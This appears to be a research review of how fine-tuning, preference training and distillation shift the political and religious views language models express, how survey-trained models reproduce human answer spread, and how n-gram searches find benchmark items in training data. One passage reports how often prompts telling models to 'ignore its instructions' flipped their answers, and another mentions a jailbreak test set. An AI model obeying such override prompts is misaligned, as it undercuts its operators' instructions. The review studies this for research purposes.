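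The covered results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models were largely repeating the option numbers they had learned. The team reversed the order of the options, so that if option 1 had been "strongly agree" in training, it became "strongly disagree" in the test. In most cases, this reversed the effect of the training mixture, whereas a model that had learned an opinion would have switched to another number. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly for SFT and heavily for the other paths.

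Every version of a training question listed its options in the same order, so a model could reach a low loss by memorizing that the answer to a question about gun laws is "2". Shuffling the options during training can prevent this. Otherwise, a high score on covered questions may show only that the model memorized option numbers, and rewording the questions alone would not reveal the problem. Learning numbers rather than opinions could also explain some of the shift on uncovered questions if one group's answers tend to have higher numbers. On the covered religion questions, evangelicals' majority answer has the higher number 67% of the time.

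### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training can correct a model that favors one group. They trained eleven versions of Llama on party questions, with Democratic agreement ranging from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version again on every mixture.

A second round of SFT brought models to equal agreement with both parties, whatever their starting preference, when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO kept more of the old preference. A model trained only on Republican answers still agreed more with Republicans after DPO on balanced data, and became neutral only when 70% of the preferred answers were Democratic. GRPO could not make that model neutral even when all the rewarded answers were Democratic, presumably because the model almost never produced a Democratic answer to reward.

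Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 Qwen versions and 8 OLMo versions never reached equal agreement, whatever the mixture. When DPO came last, the same was true of 3 Llama, 7 Qwen and no OLMo versions. So the path with the least amplification is also the one where the last set of data has the least influence.

The comparison between methods is not quite fair, because the learning rate for SFT was 40 times as high as for DPO and GRPO. This is a common choice, but it makes it easier for SFT to overwrite what the model learned earlier. The experiment shows how these recipes behave, but it doesn't prove that the SFT loss itself is better at correcting a preference.

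Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily a prompt can change their answers. The team tried to make its Llama models switch to the other party's answer. Prompts that told a model to ignore its instructions and give that answer succeeded 58% of the time on models that had been neutral from the start, but only 7% of the time on models that had started out Republican and become neutral after a second stage. These figures come from only three and two models, respectively, but across 297 versions of each of the three base models, the team also found that an early preference for either party generally made a model harder to sway with a prompt.

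Later training does not fully erase the early preference either. When the team halved the weight changes from the last stage, models that had gone from Republican to Democratic in two stages returned to the Republican side on 59% of the questions where they had sided with Democrats. Models that had been Republican throughout hardly changed. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model could therefore bring back a preference its developer believed was gone.

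### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers that favored opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from MMLU, from GSM8K or from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. None of these is an opinion survey. The team then trained three smaller models on the answers and compared students whose teachers favored opposite groups.

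| Model | Gap in agreement, covered questions | Gap in agreement, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

On average, students leaned the same way as their teachers, whichever dataset the team used. The effect is small, between 2% and 13% of the gap between the teachers, but it is still surprising that any political or religious leaning can pass through answers to school mathematics problems.

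Some of the gap may again come from a habit of choosing certain numbers. WinoGrande has two numbered options, and the share of questions answered with "1" ranged from 13% to 95% depending on the teacher, although "1" was correct for 51%. A student could learn that habit and apply it to survey questions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the teachers' choices differed much less on MMLU, which uses letters, and GSM8K has no options. Testing the students with the options reversed would help show how much of the gap comes from opinions.

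### When values change in ordinary post-training

Developers rarely train on data in which every example takes one of two opposing sides. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the views models expressed while training on popular public datasets. They used prompts from PRISM to write 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. At regular points in training, a model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Because the answers were free text, memorized option numbers cannot explain the results.

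The team reports two measures for each topic. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest level.

SFT changed the models quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised support by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged. These shifts match the balance of opinions in the datasets, neither of which was assembled to teach views on immigration. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat are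 neutral and 67% in Alpaca are supportive.

The team then continued training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is an older form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not compare the model with its starting version. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal. Most of their results fit that description, but after training on UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

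The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone or style, a problem Community Alignment was designed to solve. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as preferred. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the model rarely took that position after SFT.

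This helps explain why DPO had a strong effect in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where every comparison set one group's answer against the other's. Preference data with that much contrast can change a model's views considerably. With ordinary preference data, a developer who wants to know what views a model will express should look first at the SFT data, including the parts that seem unrelated to opinions.

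### Who rates the answers, and how developers combine the ratings

Raters influence a model too, even if nobody asks for their opinions on public issues. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training that was sometimes told to answer in a particular way, such as as a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they disagreed at least slightly on any given quality about 85% of the time.

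The paper reports that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. This figure compares odds, not scores, so if a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply is toxic, a man has about a 45% chance. The finding that Black raters rated replies 44% higher on emotional awareness than White raters did also compares odds. The abstract gives 27.9% as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness, but the detailed results give 27% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity.

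Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White raters' scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences are small but statistically significant. Training on one group's toxicity ratings did not noticeably affect emotional awareness, or vice versa.

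It is less clear whether a higher score means a better model. Black and conservative raters found more of the original replies emotionally aware, so they may define emotional awareness differently, but GPT-4o-mini scores every model by a single standard. The team checked it against two experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but did not ask Black or conservative raters to judge the models trained on their own groups' ratings. Those models may suit these groups better than the scores indicate.

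The other experiments changed how the team processed the toxicity ratings. The reductions below are relative to the same models before training, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| All ratings, agree or disagree only | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
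| Majority rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| One rating chosen per reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The paper's headline result is that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. This is the relative difference between two reductions, 0.242 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two models' toxicity differs by 0.084. It does not mean that toxicity fell by 53% or that one model was 53% less toxic than the other. The claim that five-point scales are 22% more effective than binary ones is likewise based on the relative difference between reductions of 0.242 and 0.198. The binary version also leaves out neutral ratings, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

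It is doubtful that disagreement itself was what helped, because training on averages, which also hide disagreement, achieved 95% of the reduction from using every rating. Majority voting did little better than using a single rating, probably because it often amounts to the same thing. If three people rate a reply 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the team broke such ties at random. The average, 2.67, rounded to 3, takes all three ratings into account. With ten or more raters per reply, majority votes would depend less on chance, and the gap between majority voting and averaging might be smaller. Training on unanimous ratings may have done poorly simply because only about 15% of the replies qualified.

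DPO also outperformed GRPO in the team's comparison of training methods. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. DPO on the toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243 and improved emotional awareness about as much as training for both goals did.

These experiments all measure whether models became less toxic or more emotionally aware on average, not whether they represent people who disagree. A model could use every rating, learn to avoid anything that some raters found offensive, and still give everyone the same kind of answer. To find out whether keeping individual ratings makes a model more pluralistic, researchers would have to test whether it can predict how different raters judge the same reply.

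## Training on survey answers: accuracy and spread

Surveys record how often people gave each answer, so researchers can train a model on them and check directly whether it reproduces the disagreement. Studies that have tried this seem to contradict one another. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, brought models' answers much closer to those of US population groups. Ziaei trained a model that predicted individuals better than any other in the study but kept only half of the human spread. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, models reached nearly human diversity after about 3,000 examples. The studies used different losses, test questions, measures and ways of reading the models' answers, which could account for most of the conflict.

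### Training on the shares in each group

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP, whose training part has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. For each question, it gives the share of each answer in 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people with incomes under $30,000. A prompt names one group and asks one question, and the model assigns a probability to each option letter. If $p_a$ is the group's share for answer $a$ and $q_a$ is the model's probability, the loss is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

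$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a},$$

averaged over questions and groups. This is the part of cross-entropy that training can reduce. For the invented question from the background section, with shares of 50/30/20 among people and 80/15/5 in the model, it is 0.25 nats. It grows quickly if a model neglects an answer that people do give. Lowering the model's probability for option 3 from 5% to 0.1% would raise that option's term from 0.28 to 1.06.

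The team trained four pretrained models and tested them on two sets of questions. OpinionQA has about 500 questions from Pew surveys that the team left out of training. The other set has 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey by a different organization. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the groups' answers.

| | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
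|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

The paper reports a reduction of 32 to 46% on OpinionQA and 39 to 42% on the GSS. The table's OpinionQA figures give 32 to 40%, so the 46% is doubtful. Either way, the improvement is large and carries over to another organization's survey. The table's last row shows the distance that sampling error alone would produce. For Llama 2 7B, training closed a little under half of the gap between the untrained model and that distance.

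Training also taught the models to use the group named in the prompt. On groups absent from the training data, such as people over 65, Llama 2 7B closed 43% of the gap on average, almost as much as on the 22 trained groups. The topic of the questions mattered more than whether the group was in the training data. For the three smaller models, the distance fell by 24 to 30% on questions about guns, which were not the main topic of any training survey. It fell by 54 to 67% on questions about trust in science, while one training survey was about Covid, scientists and religion.

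Suh and colleagues trained the three smaller models on random subsets to see how much data this takes. A quarter of the data brought 72 to 78% of the total improvement, but this may not show how well the models would do with fewer questions. If the team sampled pairs of a question and a group, the models would still have seen almost every question, with fewer groups for each. The chance of missing all 22 of a question's groups would be $0.75^{22}$, or about 0.2%.

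Improvement had slowed but not stopped at the full dataset size. The team estimates that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B to a distance of 0.07, still more than twice the limit set by sampling error. SubPOP already draws on 53 Pew surveys, so a dataset of that size would need many other sources.

### More accurate answers, less spread

Ziaei trained models on individual respondents' answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt contained a persona of about 60 words with the respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. Most runs used 100,000 training answers, which covered only 15 questions. The main tests took each model's single most likely answer (greedy decoding). The table shows the share of the human spread that each model kept, averaged over countries and questions. Tulu 3 is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B whose developers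 released the model from each stage.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread kept | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | 50.3% | 122% | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B after general SFT | 51.2% | 59% | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B after general DPO | 49.7% | 64% | 0.69 |
| The same, then DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 73% | 1.01 |
| The same, then SFT on survey answers | 52.9% | 68% | 0.89 |
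| The same, then DPO on survey answers | 53.0% | 62% | 0.73 |
| The same, then GRPO rewarding common answers | 47.5% | 21% | 0.84 |

Always giving each question's most common answer, regardless of persona, scores 52.6%. Survey training raised Qwen to that accuracy, and only the 70B model did clearly better. Its score of 57.9% is still below the 63.2% from giving the most common answer in each country.

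Most of the 70B model's loss of spread came before any training on survey data. General SFT cut the spread from 122% to 59%, while DPO on the survey answers lowered it from 64% to 50%. The Wasserstein distance, which is the measure that Suh and colleagues used, fell by 12 to 28% in every SFT and DPO run on survey answers, so Ziaei's models improved on that measure too. The two studies do not contradict each other on this point, because SubPOP's results do not include a separate figure for spread, and a model can get much closer to a population by correcting its average answer.

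The share of the spread that models kept also differed widely between countries. The most accurate model kept 70 to 87% in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Accuracy does not reflect this difference, since it was higher for Nigeria (60.9%) than for the United States (53.1%). The pretrained Llama had no such gap between the five Western countries and the other seven. After general SFT, the model kept 81% of the spread in the Western countries and 43% in the others, and survey training widened the gap to 76% against 33%.

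These averages cover only six questions, so one question can change how the models compare. The 70B model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Its spread on that question therefore counts as zero. On the other five questions, the 70B model kept about 59% of the spread and the Qwen model trained with SFT kept about 56%, which reverses their order in the table.

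### Test answers inside the personas

For two of the six test questions, Ziaei's personas reveal something about the answer the model has to predict. The personas describe each respondent's values in phrases such as "strongly traditional", which come from two indices that the WVS calculates from twelve survey items each. Ziaei's appendix confirms that these items include the test questions on whether men make better political leaders than women and whether homosexuality is justifiable. Two training questions are also in the indices, so the model could have learned the connection between persona and answer.

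Ziaei measured the leak by checking how much the relevant phrase helps a rule that picks the most common answer in each country. The phrase added 7.0 points of accuracy on the question about political leaders and 1.7 on the one about homosexuality, compared with 0.1 on a question outside the indices. The appendix also gives results for the four unaffected questions.

| Model | Accuracy, all six | Accuracy, unaffected four | Spread kept, all six | Spread kept, unaffected four |
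|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7% | 58.7% | 64% | 50% |
| The same, then DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 64.2% | 50% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 47.5% | 73% | 73% |
| The same, then DPO on survey answers | 53.0% | 59.6% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 61.4% | 58% | 41% |

Accuracy rises when the affected questions are left out because those questions were harder, so the leak may still have helped the models answer them. Leaving them out also changes the order of the models slightly, contrary to Ziaei's conclusion, because GPT-4o now keeps less spread than the most accurate model. More importantly, survey training now lowers Tulu's spread by 7 points instead of 14 and raises its accuracy by 5.5 points instead of 8.2. Survey training still made both models more accurate and their answers less varied, but with only four questions left, the size of the effect is very uncertain.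 The proper fix would be to rebuild the personas without the leaked items, which Ziaei did not do.

### Human diversity after 3,000 examples

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also trains on individual answers, but with ordinary SFT and many more questions. The data come from the GSS (376 questions), the WVS (53) and the American National Election Studies (44), a long-running survey of US political opinion. Each prompt describes a demographic group, for example by decade, age, sex, race, region and education. The paper measures diversity by dividing the model's collision probability by people's. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as diverse as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices.

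Three of the four instruction-tuned models, all with 2 to 4 billion parameters, started with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 on the GSS when it was trained on too few examples, then recovered with more. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of human diversity on all three surveys.

On the GSS, 3,000 examples amount to about eight answers per question, divided among hundreds of groups. That is too few for the models to have learned each group's answers. They probably learned how much survey answers tend to vary, which is useful but much easier to learn.

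The 10% figure is also a median over thousands of combinations of question and group, so individual combinations can be much further off. The paper tests the models on the same questions they trained on. It splits the data by respondent, but the human figures in the main result include the respondents used for training. Models trained on all the training data still had typical ratios between 1.01 and 1.08 when compared only with new respondents. This is good evidence that the models can represent more people answering the same questions, but it doesn't show how they would handle new questions.

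### What could explain the conflict

| | Suh and colleagues | Ziaei | *Fine-Tuning Fixes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | Answer shares in a group | One person's answer | One person's answer |
| Loss | KL divergence | DPO for the most accurate model | Cross-entropy |
| Training questions | 3,229 | 15 | 376, 53 and 44 |
| Test questions | About 500 and 133, from other surveys | 6 others from the same survey | The training questions |
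| Answer used | Probability of each option | Most likely option | Probability of each option |
| Main measures | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy and standard deviation | Collision probability |

The choice between shares and individual answers is the least likely explanation, because it made almost no difference when Suh and colleagues tested it. They replaced each group's shares with 100 separate answers in the same proportions, and the distance on OpinionQA was 0.107, against 0.106 with the exact shares. Including minority answers did matter, since training only on each group's most common answer gave a distance of 0.163, not much better than the untrained model's 0.173.

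The loss is a better candidate. For each respondent, Ziaei's DPO training marks that person's answer as preferred and a different answer as rejected. Suppose people with the same persona answer the invented question 50/30/20, and the rejected answer comes from a random one of them who chose differently. Option 1 is then preferred over option 2 in 30% of all pairs and rejected in favor of it in 21%, a ratio of 1.4. The same ratio for option 1 against option 3 is 1.6. DPO raises these ratios to the power $1/\beta$, and Ziaei set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the model that minimizes the loss multiplies the starting odds of option 1 over options 2 and 3 by $1.4^{20}$ and $1.6^{20}$, or about 840 and 12,000. If the three options start out equally likely, option 1 ends up with 99.9%. One pass through the data will not move a model that far, but more data of this kind would not bring it back to 50/30/20.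 Cross-entropy and KL divergence, by contrast, are both lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares.

The DPO models' behavior fits this account. Ziaei sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Only 3.7% of the 70B model's answers differed from those under greedy decoding, so its most likely answer must have had a probability of about 96% on average. A model whose probabilities matched each country's true shares would have changed about 37% of its answers. The spread rose only from 50% to 51%. Greedy decoding therefore does not explain the DPO models' narrow answers.

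Greedy decoding could explain the results of the SFT model, which Ziaei did not test with sampling. If a model perfectly matches a 50/30/20 split of answers, greedy decoding makes it pick option 1 every time. By the measure in *Fine-Tuning Fixes*, that model scores 1.00 from its probabilities and 2.63 from its greedy answers. Personas restore some of the variety, because different people can have different most likely answers, but they usually don't restore all of it.

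Conventional statistical models also produce answers that vary less than people's. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) fitted an ordinary statistical model to two questions about vaccines. The model's most likely answers had 71% and 83% of the variance of the human answers, or 84% and 91% of the standard deviation. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest, another conventional method, was more accurate than the best language models (58% against 52%) but kept less of the human variance (72% against about 85%).

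Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor giving each persona's average answer would keep about 31% of the spread. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's spread is below the equivalent estimate for each country, and Ziaei concludes that the model discards variation that the personas support. But giving the most likely answer can lose more variation than giving the average. For example, if one type of persona chooses options 1, 2 and 3 at rates of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another at 70%, 20% and 10%, their averages are 1.7 and 1.4, but the most likely answer is option 1 for both. The sampling test is firmer evidence, since the spread in the seven non-Western countries stayed at 33 to 34% at every temperature.

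Part of the conflict comes from the measures. Collision probability doesn't depend on the order of the options or on which of them is popular, so a model that answers 20/30/50 when people answer 50/30/20 gets a perfect ratio. Answers of 50/50/0 and 50/0/50 also have the same collision probability, although the second has twice the standard deviation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes* guards against this by reporting how much probability would have to move between options to match people's answers. The typical amount fell from between 32 and 76% before training to between 6 and 11% after training on all the data, so the models had learned more than how varied the answers should be overall.

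A model can also match the human standard deviation for the wrong reasons. Ziaei replaced some of the 70B model's answers with those of the much less accurate, untrained Qwen. When half of the answers came from Qwen, the spread reached 98% of the human level, but the Wasserstein distance rose from 0.60 to 0.70 because the extra variety was mostly error. Raising the temperature has a similar drawback, and on an ordered scale it also pulls the average answer toward the middle, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out.

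A model trained on thousands of answers about gun permits can reproduce the split on that question without learning how opinions vary in general, and fifteen training questions may be too few to learn how they vary on a sixteenth. The best evidence on new questions comes from Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions in a survey of the Baltimore area before anyone had answered them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the model without fine-tuning and 0.10 among people, which puts the model's standard deviation at roughly 77% of the human level. Fine-tuning on answers from an earlier year helped the model predict which questions would produce the most varied answers, raising the rank correlation with the real order from 0.31 to 0.43 or 0.44. The fine-tuned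 versions still underestimated how much the answers varied.

Fine-tuning on individual answers can therefore help a model recognize which questions divide people, but here it did not restore the full human spread. Even the improvement is uncertain, because the survey had asked ten of the 22 questions in 2024 and one of the two fine-tuned versions had trained on that year's answers. After fine-tuning, the predicted and actual distributions still differed significantly on at least 21 of the 22 questions. Some of the narrowness without fine-tuning probably came from sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which alone would turn a perfectly predicted 50/30/20 split into about 81/15/4 and remove over a third of the spread.

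### Pretrained or post-trained models

The starting model also matters, but how much depends on the task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person many times, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The researchers compared three pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, without survey training, on 59 Pew questions about economic matters. The questions covered the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives average Wasserstein distances.

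| Model | Version | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Pretrained | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| | Post-trained | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Pretrained | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| | Post-trained | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Pretrained | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| | Post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 |

Pretrained models were better at emulation in all 21 comparisons. Post-trained models were generally better at estimation, although the two 7B versions were nearly tied. With Qwen3 and the larger Olmo, the best option for someone who needs only the percentages was to ask the post-trained model for them. Someone who needs simulated people to talk to would do better with a pretrained model.

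Pretrained models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model can therefore make Democrats both too similar to one another and too different from Republicans. These results come from one survey, conducted in 2019. Another language model sorted the free-text answers into the survey's options, and its choices matched a human annotator's 74% of the time.

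Ziaei's results are consistent with this. The pretrained Llama, with no survey training, had the lowest Wasserstein distance of any model in that study, 0.52. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state percentages and then drew answers from them, its distance improved from 0.63 to 0.57. But its spread went from 61% to 134% of the human level, and its accuracy fell by 12 points. Drawing answers at random inevitably loses some accuracy.

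Survey training narrows the difference between pretrained and chat models. Suh and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Its distance on OpinionQA, whose questions come from the same organization as the training surveys, fell from 0.308 to 0.109, almost level with the pretrained version's 0.106. On the GSS, which a different organization runs, a larger gap remained, with the chat version at 0.148 and the pretrained version at 0.121. The models in *Fine-Tuning Fixes* had also been through general post-training, so starting with a model that gives a narrow range of answers does not rule out a good result and cannot by itself explain Ziaei's result.

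### An experiment that would settle it

Ziaei's Qwen model trained with SFT kept 68% of the spread under greedy decoding. The easiest way to test why it lost the rest is to recalculate this figure from the probabilities the model gives each option, which needs no new training. If the figure came out near 100% and the Wasserstein distance fell, greedy decoding would have caused most of the apparent loss. If it stayed near 68%, the likelier cause would be the small number of training questions.

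A full test would use one pretrained model and the 53 WVS questions from *Fine-Tuning Fixes*. Researchers would train one copy of the model with cross-entropy and another with Ziaei's DPO pairs, using the same half of the questions, the same respondents and the same number of examples. The personas would exclude anything calculated from test answers. The researchers would then test both copies on new respondents' answers to both halves of the questions, recording the most likely answer and the full probabilities. For each country, they would report the average answer, standard deviation, collision probability and Wasserstein distance.

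If the loss is responsible, the DPO model, but not the cross-entropy model, will be too narrow even on the questions it trained on. If the number of questions is responsible, both models will do worse on the new half, and repeating the experiment with five, 15 and 26 training questions will show how quickly the problem shrinks. Spectrum-tuned models, which learned from individual answers using cross-entropy, were well calibrated on the WVS without training on it, which gives some reason to expect cross-entropy to do well. None of the studies has yet compared the two losses on both familiar and new questions using the models' full probabilities.

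## Searches for benchmark items in training data

In some of the survey studies above, researchers deliberately tested models on questions from the training data. Test questions also get into training data by accident, so developers have to search for them. An n-gram search finds most copied text but does not show whether the copies changed a model's score.

### How an n-gram search works

An invented 20-word test question reads: "Should a city close its main shopping street to cars if most shop owners object but most local residents approve?" One training prompt copies the question but replaces "shop" with "store". Another paraphrases it: "Most people in a town want cars banned from the high street, but most shopkeepers are against it. What should the council do?"

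The search program first lowercases all the text and removes punctuation. It then lists every run of n consecutive words in the test question. With n = 8, there are 13 runs, starting with "should a city close its main shopping street". The program looks up each run in the training data, marks every word in the question that is part of a matching run, and compares the fraction of marked words with a threshold.

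The changed word in the copied prompt is the 13th. The 12 words before it contain five shared 8-grams, and the seven words after it are too few to contain any, so the program marks 12 of 20 words, or 60%. With n = 13 it finds nothing, because the longest shared run is 12 words. The paraphrase is a semantic duplicate that shares at most two words in a row with the test question ("but most"), so no practical value of n would find it.

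A smaller n or a lower threshold finds more altered copies but also wrongly flags more text. Survey questions are especially prone to false alarms because they often share an introduction. Suppose a survey uses the same 24-word introduction to ask whether various actions can be justified. A test question adds six words about avoiding bus fares, and a training question adds a few different words about cheating on taxes. 80% of the test question's words match the training question, even though the two ask about different things.

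| Rule for a match | Copy with one word changed | Paraphrase | Different question, same introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared 13-gram | Missed | Missed | False alarm |
| One shared 8-gram | Found | Missed | False alarm |
| 8-grams cover over 50% of the test question | Found | Missed | False alarm |
| 8-grams cover over 90% of the test question | Missed | Missed | No alarm |

A search with a large n also misses short questions. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, includes the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" That question has nine words, so a 13-gram search of the questions alone would miss even an exact copy.

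### Tulu 3's rule and the overlaps it found

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open models of that name, describes a version of the n-gram search that other projects still use. The team also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can in principle find paraphrases, but the team had trouble telling paraphrases from texts merely on similar subjects. The n-gram search gave more useful results, and it found mathematics problems that differed from test problems only in their numbers.

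The team counted a test item as overlapping with a training example if shared 8-grams covered more than 50% of the item's tokens. Matches from different training examples were not added together. The team searched only the prompts because developers often replace the responses with new ones from another model.

The team counted a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any evaluation. It dropped every dataset contaminated with tests reserved for final evaluation. If a dataset was contaminated with tests used during development, the team dropped it when doing so did little harm to the model, and otherwise removed only the matching examples.

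The table gives some of the largest overlaps the team found in public datasets.

| Training dataset | Test | Test items matched |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca (programming) | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | Do-Anything-Now (attempts to bypass safety training) | 54.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations) | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| Daring-Anteater (instructions) | MATH | 30.7% |
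| ShareGPT (chatbot conversations) | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| NuminaMath-TIR (mathematics) | MATH | 18.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MMLU | 10.3% |

These figures are shares of the test, and they can be much larger than the share of the training data that matches it. Cleaning Evol CodeAlpaca required removing only 3.5% of it, although those examples matched most of HumanEval. Reporting only that a search removed a tiny part of the training data therefore does not show that the test was mostly clean.

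The 2% limit also allows some overlap. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a dataset can match 26 of them and still pass. If a mixture had 20 datasets and each matched a different 2% of a test, together they would match 40% of it.

Two rounds of decontamination during development slightly lowered the model's performance. The earlier scores may have been slightly inflated, but the matching examples may also have been good training data for other similar problems.

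### How test questions travel between datasets

People try out chatbots by pasting in test questions, so collections of real conversations contain many of them. *Tulu 3* advises anyone using such collections to search them for benchmark items first. The problem spreads when developers build new datasets from prompts in these collections. HelpSteer2, for instance, takes most of its prompts from ShareGPT and contributes to the training split of Spectrum Suite, whose capability split includes TruthfulQA. A TruthfulQA question that a user pasted into a chat could therefore end up in the training split without anyone choosing to include it.

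Developers can lower the risk by choosing their sources carefully. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a collection of about 250 million mathematics problems. Where it could, the team used only the training splits of existing datasets. This keeps out the official test splits, but not test problems that someone had already copied into another dataset's training split.

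A language model that memorized test questions in training may also reproduce some of them when a developer uses it to write new prompts, and the resulting dataset will look entirely original. Test makers can cause overlap too, by taking their questions from popular training datasets. A developer who trained on one of those datasets did nothing unusual.

### UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2024) built the UltraFeedback preference dataset from 63,967 prompts taken from six existing datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The team included all the TruthfulQA prompts to cover truthfulness.

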